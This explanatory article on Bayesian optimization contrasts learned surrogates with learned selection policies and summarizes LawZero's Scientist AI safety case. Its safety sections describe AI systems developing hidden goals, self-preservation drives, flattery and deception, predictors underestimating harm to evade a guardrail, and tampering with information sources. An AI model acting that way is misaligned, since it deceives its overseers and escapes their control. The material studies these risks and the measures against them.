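# Learning the surrogate versus learning the selection policy in Bayesian optimization

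## How Bayesian optimization separates prediction from choice

Bayesian optimization searches for the best setting of something, such as the composition of a material or the training settings of a neural network, when each test takes a lot of time or money. It has two parts. A probabilistic model, called the surrogate, uses the results so far to predict the outcomes of untried experiments. A rule then uses those predictions to choose the next experiment. For most of the method's history, people designed both parts by hand, but a neural network can now learn either one.

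Whether a network learns the surrogate or the selection policy may matter for safety, because some researchers want scientific AI systems that predict and explain but have no goals of their own. A network trained only to forecast results seems to fit that description. A network trained to pick experiments, and graded on how well its picks turn out, fits it less clearly, even if both designs end up running much the same experiments.

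### One round of the loop

*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes the usual problem. An unknown function f(x) gives the quality of a result, where x is a list of adjustable numbers (typically no more than 20). Each evaluation takes hours or costs a lot of money, so the budget is a few hundred evaluations at most. The function is a black box, meaning that the experimenter sees its output but has no formula for it and no slope to follow uphill.

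Work starts with a few experiments spread over the range, often at random. Then the loop begins:

1. Update the surrogate with all the results so far.
2. Score candidate experiments with the acquisition rule, a fixed formula that takes the surrogate's predictions as its input.
3. Run the candidate with the highest score.
4. Add the result to the data and return to step 1.

When the budget runs out, the experimenter keeps the best setting tested or, in some versions, the setting with the highest predicted value. Very different sciences use the same loop. For example, *Towards best practices in low-dimensional semi-supervised latent Bayesian optimization* (2025) applies it to the design of antimicrobial peptides. Each round scores the candidates, evaluates the top-scoring one, and adds that candidate and its result to the dataset.

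Researchers judge a search by its regret, the gap between the best possible outcome and the best outcome found. If the true maximum is 1.5 and the best result so far is 1.0, the regret is 0.5. Researchers can't compute regret in a real search because the true maximum is unknown, so they mostly use it to test methods on problems with known answers. Geminiani and Klein (2026), in *IQS-BO*, report both the final regret and the average regret over all rounds, which favors methods that find good outcomes early.

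The textbook *Bayesian Optimization* (Garnett, 2023) explains the split between steps 1 and 2 in terms of beliefs and preferences. The surrogate encodes beliefs about what an experiment would show. Choosing an experiment also requires somebody to decide which outcomes are worth having, and the acquisition rule encodes that decision. Two laboratories could share one surrogate and still run different experiments, because one wants the highest single result and the other wants to learn where the maximum lies.

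### The Gaussian process

The classical surrogate is the Gaussian process. It treats the unknown function as random and assumes that its values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution. Two ingredients pin it down: a mean function, which gives the expected value at each point before any data come in, and a kernel, which sets how strongly the values at two points vary together. Nearby points get a high correlation and distant ones almost none. Take the kernel exp(−d²/2), where d is the distance between two points, with a prior mean of 0 and a prior standard deviation of 1. One exact result of 1.0 then moves the prediction at distance 1 to a mean of 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.80. At distance 3 it has next to no effect (mean 0.01, standard deviation still 1.00). For many results the same calculation uses matrices:

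μ(x) = kᵀK⁻¹y  and  σ²(x) = k(x, x) − kᵀK⁻¹k

Here y lists the results, K holds the kernel's value for every pair of tested points, and k holds its value between the new point x and each tested point. The mean μ and standard deviation σ describe the posterior predictive distribution, which gives the probability of each possible outcome of an experiment at x. This probability is an average over all the functions the model allows, with each function weighted by how probable it is given the results.

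This approach is elegant, but *PFNs4BO* (Müller, Feurer and colleagues, 2023) lists several limits. The computation grows with the cube of the number of results, so twice the data means about eight times the work. The normal distribution fits long-tailed data poorly. The usual kernels assume that the function is equally wiggly everywhere, and any prior knowledge has to take the form of a valid kernel, which is awkward for categories or hierarchies. The kernel also has parameters. A strict Bayesian would average over them, but that is slow, and most users fit a single best value instead.

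### Scoring the candidates

The most common acquisition rule is expected improvement, or EI. Frazier derives it from a thought experiment. Suppose one experiment remains, and afterwards the experimenter must report the best point tested. If the new result beats the current best, the gain is the difference; if it falls short, the gain is zero, because the old best still stands. The gain is unknown beforehand, but the surrogate gives a probability for every possible result, so the rule can take the average. For a normal prediction with mean μ and standard deviation σ the average has a closed form, which *Bayesian Optimisation for Mixed-Variable Inputs using Value Proposals* (2022) derives:

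EI = (μ − best) Φ(z) + σ φ(z),  with  z = (μ − best) / σ

Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. The score rises with both the mean and the standard deviation, so a candidate can score highly because its predicted value is high or because the prediction is uncertain. This is the tradeoff between exploitation and exploration.

Suppose the best result so far is 1.0. Candidate A has a predicted mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Candidate B has a predicted mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

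| Candidate | Mean | Standard deviation | z | Chance of beating 1.0 | Average gain if it does | EI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 84% | 0.13 | 0.108 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 42% | 0.36 | 0.153 |

For A the formula gives 0.1 × 0.841 + 0.1 × 0.242 = 0.108. For B it gives −0.1 × 0.421 + 0.5 × 0.391 = 0.153, so the rule picks B. B will probably not improve on the best value so far, but if it does, the improvement will be nearly three times as large as A's on average. The choice also depends heavily on the surrogate's uncertainty estimate. If B's standard deviation were 0.3 instead of 0.5, B would score 0.076 and the rule would pick A.

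Much current software maximizes the logarithm of expected improvement (EI) because plain EI is so close to zero over large regions that gradient-based search gets stuck there. Taking the logarithm doesn't change the ranking of candidates. *Joint Parameter and State-Space Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a paper on manufacturing, presents the logarithm as the numerically stable version of EI. *Autonomous Materials Exploration by Integrating Automated Phase Identification and AI-Assisted Human Reasoning* (2026) uses it with a Gaussian process to choose the conditions for real materials experiments.

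Other rules use the same predictions differently. Upper confidence bound scores a candidate by its mean plus a fixed multiple of its standard deviation, so in the example it chooses B when that multiple exceeds 0.5. Thompson sampling draws one random function from the surrogate's posterior and runs the experiment where that function peaks. If A and B were the only candidates and their predictions were independent, it would choose B about 35% of the time. Information-gain rules, also called entropy search, choose the experiment expected to most reduce uncertainty about where the maximum lies or how high it is. That score can't be computed from the table alone because it depends on how a result at one point would change the predictions elsewhere. Probability of improvement, an older rule, scores a candidate only by its chance of beating the current best and would choose A.

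Garnett compares several selection rules on one simulated function, using the same Gaussian process and the same three starting results each time. The rule based on information about the maximum's location found the maximum on the 16th experiment, EI on the 19th, and the rule based on information about its height on the 23rd. Probability of improvement, in a version that counts even the tiniest gain, had not found it after 20. One function isn't enough to rank the rules, but Garnett drew this one from the surrogate's own prior, so the predictions were as good as they could be and the differences come entirely from how the experiments were chosen.

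Choosing experiments with any of these formulas involves little planning ahead. As Frazier notes, EI is optimal when exactly one experiment remains, but it is not clearly optimal when more remain. Planning for the whole remaining budget would be better in theory, but the computation required generally grows exponentially with the number of experiments left. Garnett also sees some merit in planning less. He quotes a 1964 paper in which Harold Kushner argues that the theoretically optimal plan relies on every detail of the model, which is always somewhat wrong, so a cruder rule may do better in practice.

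The method also began with Kushner's work in the early 1960s. Jonas Močkus proposed EI in the 1970s, and a 1998 paper by Donald Jones and colleagues made it popular. Machine learning researchers took up the method in earnest after 2012, when Jasper Snoek and colleagues used it to tune neural networks.

### Where a trained network can go

Apart from the experiments themselves, each round of the classical loop takes a good deal of computing time. The loop refits the surrogate after each new result, and then an optimizer searches for the point with the highest score, usually with many restarts because the score has many local peaks. This delay hardly matters if an experiment takes a day, but it becomes a problem when evaluations are quick or when the score is itself hard to compute, as with information gain, which existing software estimates from many random samples.

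Amortization moves this computation into an initial training phase. Developers train a network once on many problems. It then handles each new problem in a single forward pass, taking new results as extra input without changing its weights. *α-PFN* (Rakotoarison, Adriaensen, Viering and colleagues, 2026) puts the training computation at about one GPU-day for a typical prior-data fitted network (a transformer trained on synthetic datasets to output the posterior predictive distribution), spread over millions of later uses. The paper's own network, which outputs information-gain scores directly, ran more than 50 times faster than the conventional calculation in some tests. Müller and colleagues compare the training to writing the code for a Gaussian process, which only has to be done once for everyone to use.

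A network of this kind is an approximation that reflects the problems it was trained on. A Gaussian process with an unsuitable kernel has a similar weakness, but its user can change the kernel quickly, whereas the network may need retraining.

Amortization can apply to the surrogate or to the rule that selects the next point. Müller and colleagues amortize the surrogate and keep a hand-written rule. *End-to-End Meta-Bayesian Optimisation with Transformer Neural Processes* (Maraval, Grosnit and colleagues, 2023) trains one network to do both jobs, and describes earlier work that kept a Gaussian process and learned only the rule. Geminiani and Klein build versions of both kinds.

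| Design | Surrogate | Choice of the next experiment | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Gaussian process | Hand-written rule | Gaussian process with EI |
| Learned surrogate | **Trained network** | Hand-written rule | Müller and colleagues |
| Learned rule | Gaussian process | **Trained network** | Geminiani and Klein, version with a Gaussian process |
| Both learned | **Trained network** | **The same network** | Maraval and colleagues; Geminiani and Klein, version without a surrogate |

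Some designs don't fit neatly into this grid. The network of Rakotoarison and colleagues computes a score from the data in one step, so mechanically it belongs in the last row, but it approximates a score that people defined by hand. *Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) instead drops the explicit surrogate and trains a transformer on simulated searches to map the history of results directly to the next experiment.

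The grid also omits what each network learned from, which can differ greatly even between networks that play the same role in the loop. Müller and colleagues train theirs to assign high probability to held-out outcomes, regardless of whether any experiment succeeded. Maraval and colleagues use the best result found so far as a reward, which amounts to training on regret, but they add a prediction task because the reward alone gives too little signal. Geminiani and Klein's network also chooses experiments, but it learns by ordinary classification on synthetic functions whose best candidate is known, and it never receives a reward for how a search went.

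## The safety argument for a predictor without goals

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, is trying to build Scientist AI, a system that can do much of a scientist's thinking without having goals of its own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio directs the research, and in September LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would put up to 300 million Canadian dollars into it. LawZero didn't design the system specifically for Bayesian optimization, and its central component, a neural network, should be able to give the probability of any statement people can put into words. But the safety argument depends on what the network learns from, which is also the main difference between a learned surrogate and a learned selection policy.

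The argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) starts from the concern that current training methods can produce "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behavior that the designers never specified and may not notice in the system's answers. A network that learns to imitate human text may also pick up human drives, including self-preservation. Developers then often reward it for answers that people like, which favors answers for their effect on the reader. This already produces flattery, and in a much more capable system it could produce deception. Staying switched on and gaining resources would also help a system reach almost any goal.

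### The three pillars of agency

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide agency into three "pillars", each of which comes in degrees:

- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A kitchen scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
- Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes in the world to others and choosing outputs accordingly.
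- Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it.

The argument is that an AI system needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances to pose a serious risk of escaping human control, so removing any one would eliminate most of that risk. Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, with no goal-directedness and very few affordances, since it only outputs probabilities. On this account, removing goal-directedness should be enough, and the limit on affordances is a backup. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview that LawZero published in March, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make the weaker claim that removing one of the three "substantially reduces" the associated risks.

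The intelligence pillar matters for ordinary Bayesian optimization. Bengio and colleagues accept that a narrow system with goals, such as one that runs a drug-discovery robot, might be safe to operate if its knowledge and actions stay within that domain. On this view, a small network that picks alloy compositions and knows nothing else poses little risk, even if its training gave it a goal. The choice between learning the surrogate and learning the selection policy matters more for safety as the network becomes more general.

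To explain goal-directedness, the authors compare a chess program with a classifier. The chess program has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained on log likelihood has none, they say, because its training score only measures how well its probabilities fit what happened. Suppose the classifier gives an event probability q. It scores log q if the event happens and log(1 − q) if it doesn't. If the event's true probability is p, the average score is

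p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)

This is highest when q = p. For an event with a true probability of 0.3, the best answer is 0.3, whether the event is a cure or an explosion. If the developers count each occurrence of the event twice, the first term doubles and the best answer becomes 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.46 when p is 0.3. The classifier then does best by overstating the event's probability, which the paper counts as a preference.

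Müller and colleagues also train their prior-data fitted networks with a score of this kind, so their surrogate looks like a good candidate for a predictor without goals. But the example only covers what the score rewards. A network could score well and still contain an internal process with its own aims, and much of the later, formal argument is about how likely that is.

The 2025 paper also describes how a goal can come from outside the network. According to the paper, a language model trained only to model human text has no goal, but somebody can write a program that puts a goal into the model's input and carries out whatever the model outputs. The whole system then pursues the goal, although nobody has retrained the network.

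### A single correct answer

Bengio and colleagues published the formal version of the argument in July 2026. It concerns a component called the Predictor, written Q, which takes a statement y and some context x and returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the probability that y is true given x. One of the paper's example statements is "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030".

Before training, a process called contextualization records direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as facts. It records almost everything else as a claim somebody made, with the source and date. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the dataset records only that the website made this claim, and the Predictor has to infer from all the evidence whether it is true. The aim is to let the Predictor learn from human writing without imitating the writers. A surrogate that learns from measured or simulated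 numbers has much less need for this step.

The training target is the Bayesian posterior Pₙ. It starts from a prior that favors simpler causal explanations and updates on a fixed dataset of n records. A Gaussian process applies the same principle on a much smaller scale, to functions instead of explanations of the world.

Requirement 3.34 states that the training objective J must have this posterior as its only minimum:

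J(Pₙ) = 0,  and  J(Q) > 0 for every other Q

The 2025 paper gives the reason for insisting on a single minimum. If two different answers scored equally well, something other than the score would determine which one the network gives, and that could be the answer's effect on the world. Such ties can occur when a question assumes something impossible, because any probability is then consistent with the data. They can also occur with self-fulfilling forecasts, where announcing a high price raises the price and announcing a low one lowers it.

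In the 2026 paper, the Predictor estimates how probable y would be if the system announced the value q. Each q has one right answer, so the Predictor never has to choose between self-fulfilling forecasts. The code around the Predictor then looks for a value of q that would still be accurate once announced. If several values qualify, the code has to choose between them by a written rule.

Bengio and colleagues call the posterior "honest", meaning that it follows from the prior and the data and does not depend on what happens after somebody reads it. It can still be wrong if the prior is poor or the data are thin.

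### Training that ignores consequences

A real network never reaches the exact minimum, so Requirement 3.36 also restricts how training approaches it. The requirement covers the training objective, the rule that updates the network, and the choice of which saved copy (or checkpoint) to keep. None of these may use a signal that rewards, penalizes, ranks or selects a predictor because of what happens when people deploy its answers, whether those consequences are observed, predicted or only hoped for.

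Checkpoint selection can easily break this rule by accident. Suppose a laboratory trains a surrogate purely on log likelihood and saves ten copies during training. It then runs a short search with each copy and keeps the one that found the strongest alloy. The training objective and updates follow the rule, but the final choice breaks it by selecting a predictor based on the results of using it. Keeping the copy that best predicts a fixed set of old measurements would be fine.

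Under this requirement, the Predictor can still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a blog post about the paper, gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and also has to predict Brazil's result. He can make his prediction accurate by predicting a loss and then playing badly. Forecasting the result is harmless unless the forecaster is rewarded for accuracy and can also affect the match. LawZero's solution is to score the Predictor only against a fixed dataset. If somebody later observes the effects of its answers, those observations can be added as ordinary records to a larger dataset for a new training run.

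The paper also states the rule mathematically, as Requirement 5.4. The requirement concerns ways of shuffling the futures of all possible worlds that share the actual past, while leaving the prior probabilities unchanged. For example, a shuffle could swap heads and tails on a future fair coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its shuffled version in exactly the same way, so a training process that favored heads would not be consequence-invariant. The paper proves that the posterior itself has this symmetry.

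Their example is a number that moves up or down by one at each step, in a direction that the system's published forecast can influence. A predictor with the symmetry must treat the positions above and below zero as mirror images. It therefore can't steer the number to +5 from both sides, because that would mean treating +5 differently from −5. It could still hold the number at zero, because zero is its own mirror image. So the symmetry rules out many kinds of steering, but not all.

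The paper acknowledges other gaps at this point. Requirement 5.4 is hard to check from a system's inputs and outputs. The paper also leaves open exactly how it relates to Requirement 3.36, though it argues that an objective which rewards a predictor for bringing about preferred outcomes would violate both.

### The scaffold and the guardrail

Probabilities do nothing until somebody uses them. In the LawZero design this is the job of the scaffold, the code that queries the Predictor and decides what to output or do. Requirement 5.19 states that explicit, audited criteria must govern every choice the scaffold makes. The paper lists several acceptable ones:

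- the training objective J and other measures computed on fixed data
- calibration, meaning how well stated probabilities match observed frequencies
- fixed test suites
- how nearly a forecast stays accurate after its own announcement
- the Predictor's own estimates of harm

An acquisition rule such as expected improvement is explicit, since anyone can read the formula. But the listed examples measure accuracy or safety, not how good an experiment's result would be. The paper presents the requirement as sufficient for its own analysis and leaves more capable scaffolds to future work, so it leaves open whether a rule like expected improvement is acceptable. People also disagree about whether moving a choice from the network into the code removes the goal.

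The paper's main example of a scaffold component is the guardrail, a check that blocks an output when the predicted risk of harm is too high. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if it is withheld. It converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would increase the predicted log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold.

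LawZero's blog post gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing this number would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns no prediction. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing the answer would raise the log-odds of harm by about 3.7.

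The guardrail does take consequences into account. The authors consider this consistent with the rest of the design, because people wrote the criterion and can inspect it, and the network that supplies the estimates was not rewarded in training for making harm more or less likely.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

The central result, Theorem 5.26, limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The designers name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight, and set a limit on how far the system may raise the log-odds of that event over its whole deployment, compared with a system that never answers. A predictor is dangerous if it would exceed this limit even with the guardrail in place. Because the guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, the authors expect a dangerous predictor to underestimate harm repeatedly, in a pattern that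 lets a harmful plan through.

At every step of training, the theorem gives:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both factors refer to "loss bands", which are groups of predictors with nearly the same training loss. Some fraction of the possible randomly initialized starting networks in each band would be dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. Training then makes some predictors in a band more likely than others, and C_bad limits how much this can multiply the dangerous fraction. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training can multiply that by at most a thousand, the probability of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million. If training could multiply it by a billion, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out.

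The proof is short. Within any band, the dangerous fraction is at most R_shell before training, and training multiplies it by at most C_bad. The fraction after training is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell in every band, and so is the average over the bands. The paper describes the theorem as "algebraic" once C_bad is assumed to exist, so the strength of the safety case depends on the reasons for thinking that both factors are small.

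For R_shell, the reason is that serious harm takes coordination. The paper's example is a Predictor used as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 healthy users, it might have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of them, a total of 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of predictors made any given error and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

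The paper describes this figure as only illustrative and notes that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The figure is so small because it treats the errors as independent. If all 10,000 errors came from a single flaw, such as a tendency to underrate slow, cumulative harm, the fraction could be close to 1%. An appendix acknowledges more generally that dangerous predictors could be much more common than the argument implies if many predictors can share the errors that matter for harm with little increase in training loss.

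The case for a small C_bad rests on Requirement 3.36. The training signal carries no direct information about which predictors would cause harm, so training could concentrate on the dangerous ones only by accident. This could happen because training responds to properties of the network, such as the size of its gradients, that might correlate with danger. One suggested test is to check whether such properties predict stand-ins for dangerous behavior among predictors with similar loss.

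The paper acknowledges that neither factor can be computed in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R_shell is small by finding many dangerous predictors in a loss band, but finding none wouldn't prove the claim. Randomly initialized networks almost never have a loss as low as a well-trained network's, so simple sampling would reveal little about the bands that matter most. Setting a stricter limit on harm wouldn't solve the problem either, because more predictors would then count as dangerous and R_shell could rise.

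LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the chance of training a dangerous system as "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions. Those conditions include the two factors that nobody has measured. So the theorem is best read as a precise account of what must be true for the design to be safe.

The paper offers a simpler argument for readers who doubt the assumption about C_bad. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the posterior, and its safety should approach that of the posterior behind the same guardrail. But this argument only covers the end of training, and it also assumes that the posterior is safe over a whole deployment. That assumption could fail because many answers that each add an acceptable risk could add up to an unacceptable total.

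### What the argument leaves out

The theorem covers one kind of failure, in which a predictor develops hidden goals or behaves as if it had them. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse of an honest predictor, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. For example, a surrogate that has no data on how two chemicals react might recommend heating them together. If they exploded, the accident would fall outside the argument because it resulted from a prediction error.

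A related limit is that the definition of danger measures risk according to the posterior, not what would really happen. If the dataset contains no sign of a hazard, the posterior may not reflect it either, and a predictor that matches the posterior will still count as safe. The paper treats this as a separate question that its theorems don't settle. It also sets aside attempts to rig the prior or the data, adversarial questions, and deployments where several predictors interact.

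The safety argument doesn't cover agentic scaffolds, meaning code that uses the Predictor to pursue a goal, and this is the exclusion that matters most for Bayesian optimization. Bengio and colleagues state that a whole system may be agentic even if its Predictor isn't. An automated laboratory that queries a surrogate, picks the experiment with the highest expected improvement and runs it might be such a system. The theorem would then apply, at most, to the surrogate. In a press release, LawZero describes agentic extensions as a direction of its current research.

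There is also no finished system to test, because the paper specifies contextualization as a set of requirements, without a complete algorithm. The authors leave tests of their main assumptions to future work. They don't want to start from an existing language model, although they think fine-tuning one with their methods could provide some early evidence.

### A generator that proposes experiments

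The 2025 paper explains in more detail how a scientific AI system without goals could help choose experiments. Bengio and colleagues describe research as a cycle in which scientists form several theories that fit the data, design an experiment to tell them apart, run it, and add the result to the data. They want Scientist AI to help with the theories and designs, and people to perform or simulate the experiments. They present this as a way to do science without reinforcement learning agents, and they explicitly connect it to research on Bayesian optimization.

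They judge an experiment by its information gain, the amount by which its result is expected to reduce uncertainty about which theory is true. Suppose two theories about a new additive are equally probable. For each of three possible experiments, the table gives the chance of success that each theory predicts and the information gain in bits.

| Experiment | Success under theory A | Success under theory B | Information gain |
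|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 0.03 |
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 0 |

Experiment 3 is the most likely to succeed, but it would provide no evidence about which theory is right. If the laboratory wants success, expected improvement would favor this experiment, while a rule based on information gain would never choose it. Bayesian optimization uses information gain to learn about the maximum, whereas the 2025 proposal uses it to learn which theory explains the data.

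There are too many possible experiments to score one by one, so the proposal is to train a network, the experiment generator, to suggest them directly. It would be trained as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to sample each option with a probability proportional to a reward. The probability of proposing an experiment would rise with its information gain. If the reward were the gain itself, the generator would propose experiment 1 about 95% of the time and experiment 2 about 5% of the time, whereas an ordinary acquisition rule would pick experiment 1 every time.

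Calculating the reward is expensive, because it means averaging over many theories and many outcomes for each experiment. So the authors add another network, which learns to estimate the information gain from a description of the experiment. Its training examples are synthetic, and Scientist AI helps to produce each one:

1. An exploratory version of the current experiment generator proposes an experiment.
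2. Scientist AI draws a relevant theory from its posterior, so more probable theories come up more often.
3. Scientist AI draws an outcome for the experiment, on the assumption that the theory is true.

Scientist AI then calculates how probable this outcome was under the chosen theory and how probable it was on average over all theories. The logarithm of the ratio is the estimator's training target. For experiment 1, if theory A is drawn and the additive works, the ratio is 0.9/0.5 and its logarithm is 0.85 bits. If the additive fails, the ratio is 0.1/0.5 and its logarithm is −2.32 bits. Success is nine times as likely as failure under theory A, so the average is 0.53 bits, the figure in the table. An estimator trained to minimize squared error would learn this average, and its output can serve as the reward for the experiment generator.

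The experiment generator is still a learned rule for choosing experiments, although this training requires no real experiments and never rewards the generator because a material turned out strong or a drug worked. The 2025 paper describes a GFlowNet as a policy or generative model trained on a reward, which makes the generator resemble a selection policy more than a surrogate. Its reward also depends on the predicted results of the experiments it proposes. If Requirement 3.36 applied to this network as well as to the Predictor, the generator would probably violate it.

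*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recognizes some of the risk, warning that a system designing experiments to reduce uncertainty might try to tamper with its sources of information. It proposes excluding such tampering from the allowed experiments and treating the system's own computations as outside the world it reasons about. It also proposes using Scientist AI as a guardrail against dangerous or unethical proposals.

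### Whether the LawZero texts conflict

The March 2026 overview seems to suggest the opposite. Fornasiere and colleagues state that Scientist AI performs no experiments and has no desire to understand more than it can deduce from past data. If two theories fit the evidence equally well, the system averages over both. It has "no drive to resolve uncertainty through intervention in the world", and users have no way to give it one.

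Part of the apparent conflict comes from the different ways in which the texts divide up the system:

| Text | Gives probabilities | Proposes ideas | Carries out actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, 2025 | Inference machine | World model for theories, separate generator for experiments | People |
| Fornasiere and colleagues, March 2026 | Estimator | Generator of hypotheses and arguments | Not the system itself, in the case of experiments |
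| Bengio and colleagues, July 2026 | Predictor | Explainer | Scaffold or people |

The texts agree that people perform the experiments. The statement about having no drive also fits the 2025 paper's design if it refers to the component that gives probabilities. That component would estimate how informative an experiment is without gaining anything if the experiment is run. The experiment generator is a separate network with its own training.

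The texts mostly describe different components. But the overview defines Scientist AI as the estimator and the generator together and, read literally, describes this whole system as having no drive to resolve uncertainty. That description is too strong for a system that includes the 2025 experiment generator, because that generator's training would reward reducing uncertainty. The overview's claim that users have no channel for adding such a drive is also hard to reconcile with the 2025 paper's warning that somebody could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and then carrying out the answers.

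The overview's safety argument also requires only the estimator to be neutral. The generator can produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, because the estimator will assess them before they have any effect. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to proof systems in computer science, where a limited but reliable verifier checks the work of a powerful but untrusted prover.

That works well for hypotheses, since the estimator can judge whether a claim is probably true. It would work less well for experiments. An estimator could reject proposals that look dangerous, but a generator could still favor some safe experiments over others for bad reasons, and all its proposals would pass. Catching this would require checking the ranking of the experiments as well as the risk of each one.

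The July 2026 paper comes closest to settling who or what should choose experiments. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues respond to the objection that a competitive scientific AI system has to run experiments and gather information. They answer that explicit code or people can do this without changing the Predictor. They add that any learned component that selects tool calls, such as database searches or simulations, should define success as improving J rather than achieving some effect in the world.

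Taken strictly, this condition would exclude a selection policy trained on regret, and the 2025 experiment generator doesn't clearly meet it either. J measures how closely the Predictor matches the posterior for the data already collected. A simulation or a longer calculation can bring the Predictor closer to that target, but a new experiment adds data and so changes the target. Information gain rewards a large expected change in the target rather than a closer match to it. The appendix leaves the design of a full agent with tools to later work, which may include a separate condition for real experiments.

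LawZero's more recent announcements are less specific. In its July press release, LawZero expects Scientist AI to speed up research through "hypothesis generation and probabilistic reasoning", and doesn't mention choosing experiments. In its September funding announcement, it expects Scientist AI to "accelerate scientific breakthroughs", which could describe either a predictor that scientists consult or one connected to an experiment generator.

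## Learning the surrogate and keeping a fixed acquisition rule

The simplest way to use a neural network in Bayesian optimization without rewarding it for good results is to have it replace only the Gaussian process. The network predicts the outcomes of possible experiments, and a formula such as expected improvement (EI) still determines which one to run. The clearest example is the prior-data fitted network (PFN), whose training on synthetic data ends before any search begins.

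### How a network learns Bayesian prediction

To train a PFN, developers first write a program that generates random functions. This program is the prior, because the network will come to treat the kinds of function it produces most often as the most probable. Müller and colleagues then put the network through the same exercise millions of times:

1. Draw a function from the prior.
2. Choose input points at random and calculate the outcome at each one, usually with some noise.
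3. Give the network some of the points with their outcomes, and the others with their outcomes hidden.
4. Have the network output a probability distribution for each hidden outcome.
5. Take the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome, and adjust its weights to reduce this penalty.

A network that gave the true outcome a probability of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.69, and one that gave it 0.1 gets 2.30. Training minimizes the average penalty over everything the prior can generate:

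L(q) = E[−log q(y | x, D)]

Here D is the set of visible results, x is a point with a hidden outcome, y is that outcome, and q is the network's prediction.

The prediction with the lowest average penalty is the posterior predictive distribution, even though this procedure never applies Bayes' rule. Suppose the prior contains two equally common kinds of material, one that passes a strength test 80% of the time and one that passes 20% of the time. The network receives the result of one test and predicts the result of a second test on the same material. In 1,000 training examples, the first test succeeds about 500 times, 400 with the better kind and 100 with the worse. In those 500 cases, the second test succeeds 320 + 20 = 340 times, or 68%, so the prediction with the lowest average penalty after one success is 68%.

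Bayes' rule gives the same figure. One success raises the probability of the better kind from 50% to 80%, and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The general argument also groups the training examples by what the network sees. Many different functions agree with the same visible results D, so the hidden outcome at x varies from one example to the next. Call its distribution p. Within the group, the average penalty is

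H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first term is the entropy of p, which doesn't depend on the network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. The best network therefore outputs p for every D and x. This p is the posterior predictive distribution, because it is the average of each function's prediction, weighted by that function's probability given D.

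A real network almost never sees the same D twice, so it has to generalize between similar datasets, and its answers are approximate. Müller and colleagues checked the approximation on a simple Gaussian process, where they could calculate the exact answer. The network didn't match the exact answer after training on 100,000 or fewer synthetic datasets, but it came close with 20 million or more.

Learning the surrogate is attractive mainly because the prior only has to be something a computer can sample from. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) points out that complicated priors, such as those built from scientific simulators, make conventional Bayesian methods even more computationally demanding.

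### From bins to expected improvement

A PFN divides the range of possible outcomes into bins and gives each bin a probability, spread evenly within the bin, instead of outputting a mean and a standard deviation. This turns the prediction of a number into a classification problem. In earlier work on PFNs, the group found that this approach worked clearly better than a conventional numerical output.

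EI is easy to calculate from the bins. Suppose the best result so far is 1.0 and the network gives a candidate these probabilities:

| Outcome | Probability | Average gain over 1.0 | Contribution to EI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.5 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5–1.0 | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0–1.5 | 30% | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| 1.5–2.0 | 10% | 0.75 | 0.075 |

The candidate's EI is 0.150. If the best result were 1.25, which falls inside a bin, only the upper half of that bin would count, contributing 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.125 = 0.019. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the table's would give an EI of 0.143, so the distribution's exact shape makes little difference here. The shape can matter much more for, say, a reaction that either fails completely or works very well, because bins, unlike a normal distribution, can represent two separate peaks.

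To find the candidate with the highest score, Müller and colleagues run a large random search and then improve the best candidates by following the score's gradient, which they can calculate through the network. They also tried probability of improvement and upper confidence bound, but chose EI because it worked reliably.

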